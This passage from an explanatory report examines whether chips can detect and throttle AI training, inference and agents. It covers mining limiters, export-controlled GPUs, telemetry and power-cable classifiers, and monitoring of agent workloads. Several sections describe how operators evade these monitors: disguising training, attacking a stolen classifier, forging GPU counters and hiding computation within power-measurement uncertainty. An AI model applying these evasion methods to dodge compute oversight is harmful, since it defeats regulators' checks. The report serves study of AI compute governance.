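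The results for AI were more modest. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* tested a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, partly to see whether old mining cards could ease the GPU shortage that American export controls had caused in China. Avoiding fused instructions made prefill up to 2.3 times as fast for compressed versions of the model, but did not help the uncompressed ones. Even then, prefill reached only 14% to 45% of the speed predicted by scaling an A100's speed to the mining card's smaller number of multiprocessors. Decode reached 39% to 78% of the speed predicted from memory bandwidth.

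Prefill had the larger shortfall, as expected from a limit on arithmetic, but the slowed fused multiply-add was probably not the only reason. The card's tensor cores, specialised units for multiplying matrices, also appeared to be unusable, which is a suspected cause according to both niconiconi and the study. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, could not use the card's fast 16-bit arithmetic either.

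Other limits on the 170HX were harder to work around. It has 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 4 billion weights at two bytes each, and its link to the rest of the computer carries less than a gigabyte per second. An owner could widen the link by soldering but could not move it to a newer, faster standard. niconiconi thought modified firmware was unlikely to help because the card checks for Nvidia's signature.

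### The RTX 5090D and its three-second rumour

Since October 2023, American export rules have rated chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak TOPS × bits per number

If a chip can use several number formats, the highest result counts. A chip typically performs twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so a maker cannot lower the score just by quoting a different format. Controls begin at a TPP of 4,800 for cards neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

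Nvidia's figure of 3,352 AI TOPS for the ordinary RTX 5090 is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that Nvidia's tensor cores can exploit a pattern in which at least two of every four values are zero. Skipping the zeros doubles the advertised rate. The export rule does not count this gain, so the figure has to be halved:

RTX 5090: 3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D: 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750

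The 5090D falls 1% below the threshold. It has the same main arithmetic units, clock speeds and 32 gigabytes of memory as the ordinary 5090. Nvidia had removed some of the arithmetic units from the previous generation's RTX 4090D and lowered its power limit. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* notes that 4090D owners could regain the lost performance by raising the power limit and overclocking the card.

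Before the 5090D went on sale, its hardware was expected to match the RTX 5090's, according to leaks. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* inferred that Nvidia would slow AI software with something like the mining limiter. It warned that such a limiter could fail in the same ways the mining limiter had, and that the people trying to defeat it might now include a government able to obtain unrestricted drivers by espionage.

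In January 2025, a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell claimed that Nvidia's RTX 5090D would limit itself after three seconds if it detected AI work, cryptocurrency mining or the use of several GPUs together. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* reported the claim from a machine translation. Tom's Hardware repeated it but added that generative AI was apparently unaffected, which is hard to understand because running a generative model is AI inference.

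Neither report tested a card, so they don't establish that the detector existed. An easy test would be to run a language model for a minute and see whether its speed drops after three seconds, much as 2Miners had done with Ethereum mining. There is also reason to doubt the story, because TPP measures a chip's theoretical maximum speed, and a card that ran at full speed until a detector stopped it would still score 6,704. Nvidia would have needed the fixed cut anyway, so a detector could only have been an extra precaution.

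Nvidia probably made the cut by restricting the tensor cores, since the main arithmetic units and clock speeds were unchanged. That would slow prefill by up to 29% but barely affect decode for a single user, because the card kept its full memory bandwidth. Games also use tensor cores for image upscaling, but HotHardware did not expect upscaling to suffer.

SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* says that as American restrictions tightened in 2025, Nvidia reportedly told its partners to cancel orders and stop shipments of the 5090D. A new rule limited memory bandwidth to 1.4 terabytes per second, and both the 5090D and the ordinary 5090 had about 1.79. According to leaks before its launch, the replacement, the RTX 5090 D v2, would have a narrower memory connection to reduce bandwidth to 1.34 terabytes per second, and its memory would be cut to 24 gigabytes.

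The lower bandwidth should slow single-user decode by about a quarter. The smaller memory reduces the largest model that fits, at two bytes per weight, from about 16 billion weights to 12 billion. In *Second best not good enough, says China*, Peddie says the card also had a firmware lock on its AI arithmetic and that its reduced memory made it unsuitable for serious AI work. Calling it unsuitable seems too strong for inference, since many useful models fit in 24 gigabytes and the card still had about a third more memory bandwidth than an RTX 4090.

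Peddie reports that in May 2026, Chinese customs told shipping companies and card manufacturers that it would not approve imports of the v2 card. The report originated with the Hong Kong website HKEPC, which said card manufacturers had confirmed receiving the notices. Customs gave no reason, and Nvidia had not commented publicly when Peddie wrote. Analysts guessed that Beijing objected to Chinese customers paying top prices for a deliberately weakened card.

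### When makers chose recognition

Nvidia's two responses to mining in 2021 are the clearest example of when a chip maker needs to detect workloads. Nvidia needed a detector on GeForce cards because it wanted to slow mining without affecting other uses. The CMP 170HX was meant for mining, so Nvidia could discourage other uses by restricting whatever mining did not need. Throttling AI on general-purpose accelerators is more like the GeForce problem. Fixed limits like those on the CMP would suit a chip sold for a single permitted use, such as a scientific chip with weak 16-bit arithmetic.

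AMD and Nvidia could eventually stop relying on recognizing FurMark because their concern was power, which a card can measure or estimate directly. The program's name had only been a rough sign that the card might draw too much. There is no equivalent measurement for enforcing a policy against dangerous uses of AI, since AI and other work can share kernels. If a policy instead limits how much computation anyone can do, the chip can count operations without identifying their purpose.

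Mistakes also did little harm in the cases where makers used recognition. If the driver missed a new stress test, Nvidia could add it in the next update, and an owner whose stress test ran slowly lost very little. Mistakes matter much more under export rules, because an exported chip may never receive another update. Officials also need a limit they can check from a specification, which favours a fixed cut such as the 5090D's.

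As the 5090D suggests, a maker could compromise by slowing the arithmetic that AI uses most and accepting some harm to other programs. This compromise is easier to accept on a gaming card than in a data centre, where scientific simulations may use the same matrix units as a language model.

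## How reliably can monitors recognise AI training and inference?

A detector could spare a scientific simulation from throttling if it could distinguish it from a language model that uses the same matrix units. Two studies tested how well a monitor can recognise AI work on current chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the readings that GPUs report about themselves, and their detector was right about 98% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in a GPU's power cable and achieved about 97% accuracy.

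Both teams were looking for secret training, because many proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but not inference. A limiter on the use of AI would have to identify inference, which these detectors mostly treat as benign.

### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, the Nvidia software library behind the nvidia-smi tool, to record nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the GPU, and none exposes a model's weights or data.

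They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to a B200, one of Nvidia's large data-centre chips. Of these, 867 trained a model. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else. Another 352 runs did inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 covered scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle GPUs.

The detector calculates 166 numbers from each window of readings, which is usually 30 seconds long. These include the average and spread of each reading, how regularly the power rises and falls, and how quickly memory fills up. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers to choose a class, and the forest combines the trees' results. Rahman and Tajdari tested the forest only on runs it had not been trained on.

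The forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows as training or not training. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. This false-positive rate is useful because Ansari had found none published for detecting training from power draw, although this detector relies only partly on power. The published rates imply that about 54% of the windows came from training, which is the accuracy a detector would get by flagging every window. Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones.

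These figures include disguised training, but the forest had been fitted to other runs that used the same disguises. It made no mistakes on undisguised work when fitted to runs from all nine GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld every run of a particular program, accuracy on that program averaged 97.6%, which is a better guide to how the forest would perform on unfamiliar software.

Accuracy also depends on which GPUs the detector was trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a forest on eight of the nine GPU models, it scored at least 99% on undisguised runs from the ninth, whichever model they left out. Many of the programs were the same on every GPU, so this tested new hardware more than new software. A forest trained on a single data-centre model was usually more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models, but one trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on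 data-centre GPUs.

The likely reason is that the chips differ so much in size. The laptop chip has 6 gigabytes of memory and the B200 has 192, so a model that fills the laptop chip's memory takes up only about 3% of the B200's. In the version they recommend for deployment, Rahman and Tajdari therefore removed absolute levels of power and memory from the step that separates training from inference, and kept only patterns over time. A chip maker could avoid the problem by training a separate detector for each chip model it sells.

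### What gives training away

Training a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, because training includes a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari hold that no disguise can remove the extra energy use, since a program that skips the backward pass is no longer training the model. However, a monitor cannot see how many tokens the GPU has processed. The GPU could use the same energy by running the model on three times as many tokens, so high energy use alone does not show that it is training.

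Static measures of a workload, such as arithmetic intensity, are also not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, most of them ordinary inference, and calculated that 101 (35%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training. Some prefill runs matched training almost exactly, but the decode runs did not.

The more useful evidence is how the load changes over time. A training program repeats the same cycle for hours or weeks, while an inference server is busy when requests arrive and may be idle in between. Many of the forest's 166 numbers therefore measure repetition, idle time, or how soon memory use levels off.

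Training on several GPUs is easier to recognise because the chips must keep exchanging results. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on machines with up to eight GPUs, the detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training, even with disguises it had not been trained on. They attribute this to traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. But none of the detector's nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so it must have relied on the traffic's side effects, perhaps on power or utilisation.

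Readings taken once a second are too slow to follow individual training steps. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, one full training cycle of a 14-billion-parameter model took 1.24 seconds, and a monitor needs at least two readings per cycle to detect the rhythm. They took about ten million samples a second using a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, clamped around the auxiliary power cable of an Nvidia H200.

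Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 510 were of training and 170 were of inference, using 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 were of 25 workloads that they classed as non-AI. A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI with 97% accuracy, including for language models it had not learned from. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate.

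The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory limits this step, so the arithmetic units do less work and the power drops briefly. Almost all the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. A practical sensor could therefore be much simpler than theirs. However, they tested only one card, so it is unclear how well a detector trained on it would work on others.

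Other researchers had already used similar signals to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues that applied a random forest and other classifiers to hardware performance counters to look for covert mining. Gargiulo and Kulp mention MagTracer, a 2023 system that detected mining on hijacked GPUs from the GPUs' magnetic fields. Both systems were meant to alert somebody to the mining and did not slow it.

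### How often a flag would be right

Suppose 100 of 10,000 GPUs are secretly training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the detector would flag 99 of them, along with 303 (3.06%) of the 9,900 GPUs doing something else. Only 99 of its 402 flags, or about a quarter, would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of GPUs that are training, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

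p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

| Share of GPUs that are training | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If 1% of GPUs are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the measured rate, for 90% of flags to be correct. The forest outputs a probability, so a regulator could bring the rate closer to that by raising the threshold for a flag, but would then miss more training.

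This calculation assumes each GPU is classified once, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's rates appear to apply to 30-second windows, of which there are 2,880 a day. Mistakes probably cluster, because a simulation that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. In that case, observing more windows would not help. If mistakes were random instead, a GPU that was not training would collect about 88 false flags a day and one that was training would collect about 2,850 correct ones, so a monitor could tell them apart within minutes by counting flags. An overall false-flag rate of 3.06% is compatible with either pattern.

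False positives matter more for a throttle than for an inspector, because an inspector can ask the operator what the GPU was doing, while a throttle would already have slowed the job. The number of jobs wrongly slowed depends on where the chip is used. In a data centre built for language models, nearly all the work is AI, so a limiter aimed at AI would wrongly slow few jobs. In a university cluster shared by physicists and machine-learning groups, a 3% error rate would cause regular complaints.

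### When the operator hides the training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises for training, aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, and then retrained the detector to recognise them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

A forest that had learned only from ordinary workloads detected less than 40% of the disguised training in seven of the 18 disguise families that Rahman and Tajdari tested, and none in one family. After retraining on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A monitor in the field would also face disguises it had not been trained on, so they withheld one family at a time, retrained the forest on the rest, and tested it on the withheld family. Gargiulo and Kulp did the same with the four disguises in their study, which added 680 recordings.

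| Readings | Disguise, unseen by the detector | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Average of 18 families | 95.2% |
| Telemetry | Average of all 20 families, including two designed with knowledge of the detector | 92.2% |
| Telemetry | The two families designed with knowledge of the detector | 87% and 43% |
| Power cable | Three of the four disguises | at least 99% |
| Power cable | The hardest disguise | 48% to 88% |
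| Power cable | The hardest disguise, with an added rule | at least 98% |

(Gargiulo and Kulp give the telemetry average as 98.2%, which is actually the forest's accuracy on the whole collection of runs.)

A real adversary would try several disguises and keep the one that worked, so averages like these are a poor guide to how often the detector would catch one. Even among the 18 families designed without inside knowledge, the detector caught only 59% of the most successful family.

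For the last two families, Rahman and Tajdari let the attacker study the detector from the previous round, which they call a disaster scenario comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. The best resulting attack evaded that detector 94% of the time. Retraining the detector on other attacks of this kind raised average detection to 87% for one family and 43% for the other.

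If a limiter were built into a chip, every buyer would own a working copy of the detector. Even without reading its code, a buyer could disguise a workload in different ways and see which versions ran at full speed. NBMiner's developers needed about three months to get partly around Nvidia's revised limiter, and they had far less money than an AI company. The chip maker could retrain the detector in response, but the new version would only reach chips whose owners accepted the update.

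In the power-cable study, the hardest disguise to detect involved a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model, so the optimizer update is very short. Gargiulo and Kulp's forest detected between 48% and 88% of this fine-tuning (95% interval across the seventeen models). Detection rose to at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the drop in power during the update directly.

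The improvement, though encouraging, overstates how well the detector would do against a new disguise, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this one in mind. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the rule. They set its threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on the recordings they had. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and 2.5 for another. The larger increase is almost as big as the whole false-alarm rate in the telemetry study.

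Hiding training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp reported that, on four of the models, the four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. The disguise that was hardest to detect reduced speed by 34% on one model and by more than 60% on the other three. These figures understate its effect because it uses light fine-tuning, which is normally much faster than full fine-tuning.

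As with decoy memory reads in Ethereum mining, disguising training slows it down, which is part of what the throttle is meant to do. If a limiter halved the speed of any training it recognised, an operator who lost 60% of their speed to a disguise would train faster without it. The disguise would be worthwhile only if the limiter cut speed by more than 60%. Similarly, according to Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners could escape detection by limiting their mining, but would earn less.

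A throttle that detects training only some of the time would still slow it, but by less. Suppose a throttle halves the speed whenever it detects training, but detects disguised training in only 43% of windows. The disguised training would then run at 1 − 0.43 × 0.5, or about 79%, of its unthrottled speed. If detection varies between forms of the disguise, however, an operator could choose a form that the throttle almost never detects.

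Some disguises raise the power draw of the rest of the computer, which an inspector with a meter at the wall could notice but a detector inside the GPU could not. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its total power with what the GPU reported. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI or scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with several of the disguises, because they kept the CPU busy.

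Neither study tested everything a well-funded operator could do. Rahman and Tajdari used PyTorch for all their disguises and did not test attackers who write their own GPU kernels. Their largest machine had eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier training run uses, although their multi-GPU results suggest that large runs would be harder to hide.

### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the readings being genuine. On an ordinary machine, NVML readings reach the monitor through software that the operator controls, so the operator could send made-up numbers or a recording of permitted work. The forest would then classify the recording correctly, but its answer wouldn't show what the machine was actually running. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that retraining cannot solve this problem.

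This problem is less serious for a cloud provider, which controls the host computer and wants to know what its tenants are doing. Rahman and Tajdari say that if an outside regulator were monitoring the operator, the hardware would have to protect the counters from tampering, sign the readings so that nobody could replace them in transit, and verify that the monitoring software was unaltered.

Current chips fall well short of this. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) say that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use. Nvidia offers a confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's work from the machine's owner. But Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke it cheaply, and Nvidia does not claim it can withstand advanced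 physical attacks.

A limiter in signed firmware would avoid part of the difficulty, because the firmware could read the counters and lower the clock itself, leaving no report for the operator to forge. To evade the limiter, an operator would have to attack the firmware or the chip, or disguise the work.

Monfared and colleagues asked what an outsider could learn if neither the host nor the GPU were trustworthy. They send the GPU puzzles and time its replies. Each puzzle contains fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance, and solving it quickly takes a large share of the GPU's memory or arithmetic units. A GPU that is busy with something else replies late. On a T4, an older data-centre GPU, one type of puzzle took longer when a small language model was also running, and longer still with a bigger model. Another test checks whether a block of random data is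 still in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere would take longer.

These delays show how busy a GPU is but not what it is doing, and a game could cause them as easily as a language model could. Some of the puzzles also use a lot of power. Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as rough indicators of use and do not claim that these would defeat a determined adversary.

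### What a power meter cannot rule out

The main advantage of a probe on the power cable over telemetry is that it does not rely on the operator's software. The inspector must own the probe and have physical access to the machine, and probably a continuous presence on site. Even a perfect meter leaves a lot of room for hidden work, because a chip's energy use does not reliably indicate how many operations it performed.

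Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much. Their starting point is that

total energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead.

An electricity meter measures only total energy use, and the same total could come from very different amounts of computation. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to switch as many transistors as possible.

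Suppose the operator admits to some 16-bit work and the inspector can confirm that it ran. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that this work takes up. Depending on the data, each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the inspector cannot tell which. The operator could spend the difference on hidden 8-bit work at as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. The overhead is uncertain by another 41.2 watts. An A100 running hidden operations at its full 16-bit rate of 312 trillion a second would need about 159 watts for them, so the uncertain overhead could supply about 41.2 / 159 = 0.26 of the chip's capacity. As a share of that capacity, the energy available for hidden work allows at most

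(2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 × h + 0.26 ≈ 2.14h + 0.26.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the admitted work leaves free. Since an A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, the limit on time is

2 × (1 − h).

Hidden work has to stay under both limits. The first rises with h and the second falls, so the operator can hide the most work where they meet. They meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, the meter therefore cannot rule out that the operator hid more operations than the chip could perform doing only 16-bit work for the whole period.

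This upper bound is cautious because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once, and because the hidden operations that use the least energy are multiplications of zeros, which do no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also compared an honest run and a dishonest run that used the same total energy on a real card. The dishonest run hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. An inspector who could repeat the declared work and make several further checks could reduce the upper bound to about 6%, but one of those checks requires an independent reading of the clock speed, which no inspector can yet obtain.

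These results are compatible with the 97% accuracy of the power-cable detector because the two studies addressed different questions. Kimpson and colleagues asked how much computation had taken place, using only the total energy, while Gargiulo and Kulp used how the signal changed from moment to moment to identify the kind of computation. Power readings may be better suited to identifying the kind of computation than the amount. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Kimpson and colleagues derived a worst case and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four disguises.

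### From spotting training to slowing inference

Rahman and Tajdari's main results come from a detector that classifies work as either training or not training. The second class includes inference, rendering, mining and idle GPUs, so the 98% accuracy is a poor measure of how well the detector could single out inference. The version they recommend for deployment first checks whether the work is AI of any kind. A limiter on all AI would need that check, but the detection and false-positive rates above are for training.

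Gargiulo and Kulp's test is more relevant because their detector had to separate inference from non-AI work. However, they recorded only forward passes over 512-token texts, which resemble prefill, and no decoding. This made the comparison stricter, since training and inference differed only in the task, but it is unclear whether the detector would recognise a chatbot generating replies.

Their non-AI workloads were also unlike the software that a limiter would have to leave unrestricted. Apart from an idle GPU, they were mostly single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers or copying memory. Several, including 16-bit matrix multiplication, are building blocks of language models. The forest's ability to tell these from complete models is impressive, but a weather simulation or a game mixes many operations and changes over time.

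Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider range of inference, with language models of up to 671 billion parameters, but they list serving many users at once as a gap in their data. Commercial providers normally run their models this way, and it raises the arithmetic intensity of decoding.

Inference may also be inherently harder to recognise. Training includes an optimizer update that the operator cannot leave out. Inference has no comparable step of its own, because training includes the same forward pass and other software can use the same kernels. Some of the metrics that Rahman and Tajdari designed to identify inference measure how often the GPU is idle and how often it switches between idle and busy. These depend partly on when requests arrive, and an operator can rearrange requests without changing the model's answers. Disguising inference could therefore be easier than disguising training,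 but both studies tested only disguises meant to hide training.

*Wave*, a system that Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) presented at a computer architecture conference in March, looks closely at inference. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it reads 24 performance counters for each kernel and identifies families of inference workload with 87% to 93% accuracy. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a different task: checking whether a model is at least as large as its operator claims, or no larger. A customer could use this check to confirm that a cloud provider was running the model they had paid for. In both tasks the program is assumed to be a language model, so neither shows that a monitor could distinguish inference from everything else a GPU might run. A limiter aimed only at AI agents would also have to distinguish agents from other inference.

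*Wave* also slows the programs it monitors. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, which means that a program takes 13 to 54 times as long to run while being monitored. Such monitoring would slow every workload more than most throttles would. Much of the overhead comes from Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for debugging kernels. A chip maker might avoid a good part of that overhead by reading the same counters in firmware.

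The detectors in these studies classified recordings, and none of them controlled a throttle. Rahman and Tajdari suggest connecting their detector to hardware that restricts performance, but they did not build such a system. A lack of computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, because 400 decision trees need only a few thousand comparisons for each window.

Stability could be a bigger difficulty, because throttling alters the signals that trigger it. A throttled chip draws less power and repeats its cycles more slowly. A detector trained only on chips at full speed might stop recognising the workload once the chip slowed, release the throttle, and then recognise the workload again. To prevent this, designers would have to train the detector on throttled chips as well, or keep the throttle on for a fixed time after each detection.

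Detection speed also matters. A five-second delay is negligible in a training run that lasts for weeks, but a chatbot can finish a short answer in less time. A limiter that took five seconds to detect a workload would hardly affect someone who asked one question at a time on their own computer, but it could stay on almost continuously on a busy server handling back-to-back requests.

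## Can a chip tell an AI agent from other inference?

An AI agent is a language model combined with ordinary software that acts on what the model writes. The software, which runs mostly on CPUs, stores the goal, runs the tools and decides when to call the model again. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose commands run on one machine while a physically separate GPU server handles only the calls to the model.

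### One agent task and one chat request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test.

1. The agent's software builds a prompt from the request, its standing instructions and a description of each tool. The GPU prefills this prompt.
2. During decode, the GPU produces a short piece of text, which happens to be a command to run the test.
3. The software recognises the command and runs it on a CPU. Meanwhile the GPU waits or works for somebody else.
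4. The software adds the test's output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The GPU has kept its earlier results for each token in a store called the KV cache, so it prefills only the new text.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a command.

In a chat, the GPU prefills a question and decodes an answer. If the user asks a follow-up, the server adds it to the end of the prompt and reuses the cache, as it does for an agent. The GPU runs the same kernels to write a command as to write a sentence, because both are sequences of tokens, and only software outside the GPU treats the command as something to execute.

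In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged about 357,000 model calls made by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for 43 developers. A typical call reused about 119,000 tokens from the cache, prefilled 875 new ones and generated 214. Pasting a page of text into a chatbot and getting a few paragraphs back would take matrix multiplications of about the same size. But attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones, moves far more data over 119,000 tokens than in a short chat. A chat about a report of that length would move just as much.

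### How agents differ on average

The best direct comparison comes from Microsoft's services. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyses 17 million model calls from a research agent and 104 million from a workplace chatbot.

| | Research agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per user request | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Calls that software made without new user input | 89% | 60% |
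| Median calls per session | 13 | 3 |
| Share of prompt tokens reused from the cache | 80% | 27% |
| Median pause between calls | 8.4 s | 7.9 s |

The agent made more calls and reused more of its context than the chatbot, but their pauses were almost the same length. The chatbot also called tools, and software initiated most of its model calls. Arya and colleagues therefore treat agency as a matter of degree, which is a problem for a limiter because someone would have to choose a cutoff for what counts as an agent.

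Other measurements also show that agents use long prompts and produce short outputs. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. The median call had 70,026 input tokens, nearly all of them cached, and 188 output tokens. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran controlled tests of Claude Code with two open-weight models. The GPUs reused 85% to 99.5% of input tokens and spent over 90% of their model time in decode.

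Individual tasks vary much more than these figures suggest. Coding agents in the *TraceLab* data averaged 8.8 model calls per request, but the median request led to only two tool calls, and at least a quarter led to none. On the GPU, a request that uses no tools looks like an ordinary chat request. One model that Yuan and colleagues tested failed so often to edit files that one task took 786 turns. It averaged 109 turns on the same set of tasks, or 18 when they let it reason before acting. A detector that counted calls would therefore respond partly to how well the model was working.

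The operator can also change some of these statistics. The model behind Microsoft's research agent reused 89% of the context on average when consecutive calls went to the same server group. Reuse fell to 29% when the same model took the next call on a different group in the same region. An operator could route calls this way to make an agent look less like one, but would have to recompute much of the context.

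### What remains when many users share a server

An agent running alone is fairly easy to spot from its power draw. For *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a single coding agent on two GPUs. Together the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was generating and about 150 watts while a tool was running. But average power was 785 watts, so the pauses for tools were a small part of even this run.

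Commercial servers combine requests from many users, and one agent's pause is then filled by other people's work. In the *TraceLab* data, the model was generating for about 41% of the time it took to answer a request, and tools ran for most of the rest. If n agents share a server and pause independently, the chance that none of them needs the GPU at a given moment is

(1 − 0.41)^n.

If agents pause independently, the chance that all of them are paused at once is 59% for one agent, 12% for four, 1.5% for eight and 0.02% for sixteen. The on-off pattern therefore largely disappears with quite a small number of agents. Real pauses may not be independent, for example if one company starts many agents at the same moment.

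Power measurements of batched chat are consistent with this. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, GPU power rose from 662 watts at one request per second to 792 watts at four, then barely changed up to sixteen. They did not test batched agents. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 runs of models serving chat, code and mathematics prompts, with no tool loops. Power changed fastest at intermediate numbers of simultaneous requests, before the GPU reached its power limit. Some pattern in power use therefore remains under moderate batching, but it comes from prefill and decode, which chatbots and agents both perform.

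On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests fell at night to 17.6% of the daytime level while GPU power stayed at 80%. Total power is evidently a poor guide even to how many requests a cluster is handling, let alone what kind.

Prompt length is a more promising signal because batching does not average it away. To decode one token for each of n users, the chips read the model's weights once for everybody, but they must read each user's KV cache separately. If the weights take up W bytes and each cache takes up C bytes, the share of these reads that goes to the caches is

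nC / (nC + W).

Arya and colleagues estimate memory use from a public 70-billion-weight model, which stores 327,680 bytes of cache per token. At two bytes per weight, the weights (W) take up 140 gigabytes. The table below shows the shares for 32 users. The two Microsoft rows use the peak context of a median session, and the short chat is a made-up example.

| Workload | Tokens of context per user | Share of reads that goes to caches |
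|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 2,000 | 13% |
| Microsoft's chatbot | 34,000 | 72% |
| Microsoft's research agent | 84,000 | 86% |

A detector could easily separate the short chat from the research agent. Separating the agent from Microsoft's actual chatbot would be much harder, because workplace chats already include a lot of context. Cache traffic also depends on the model's design and on how many users share the server, so a detector would have to account for both. Because it would be detecting long context, it could mistake a lawyer's chat about a contract for an agent and miss a short agent task.

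A single chip may not process an agent's entire task. Sessions of Microsoft's research agent used an average of 4.5 server groups across three regions. Some providers also run prefill and decode on different machines, so neither machine runs a complete model call. To reconstruct the agent's loop, a chip would need software to label which requests belong together.

### Legitimate work that looks like AI inference

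A limiter on all inference would not need to recognise agents, but it would also affect other programs that use neural networks. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) say in *Governing Through the Cloud* that graphics and scientific computing sometimes use AI accelerators, and that a cloud provider could probably tell these workloads from AI. This is plausible for conventional graphics and simulations, but less so for newer programs that include a neural network or use the same matrix units as AI.

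Many games, for example, now draw each frame at low resolution and use a neural network to fill in the missing detail. Recent versions of Nvidia's upscaler use a transformer, the type of network used in language models. At 60 frames per second, the network runs every 16.7 milliseconds, alternating with ordinary drawing. That rhythm would help a detector that samples quickly recognise a game, but it would not show up in readings taken once a second.

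Learned weather models are harder to distinguish from chatbots and agents because they are also neural networks. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, each covering six hours, and feeds each result into the next step. This resembles decode, which feeds each new token back into the model. But each step processes the whole globe in parallel, which is more like prefill. Learned models of fluids and materials often work in a similar way. If a limiter slowed these models, its detector might have correctly identified a neural network, and the mistake would be in a policy that covered all AI instead of only chatbots or agents.

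Some scientific programs use the matrix units heavily without containing a neural network. For example, a program can solve a large system of equations by doing most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and then correcting the result in 64-bit. The first stage is a long run of low-precision matrix multiplications, like prefill. Ansari mentions a proposal to recognise AI by the ratio of multiply-accumulate operations to all instructions, and this solver would have a high ratio. A detector with access to number formats could identify the solver by its 64-bit correction, unless the programmer built the high-precision arithmetic out of low-precision operations, which is also possible. Ansari also warns that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

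### Where training and inference blur

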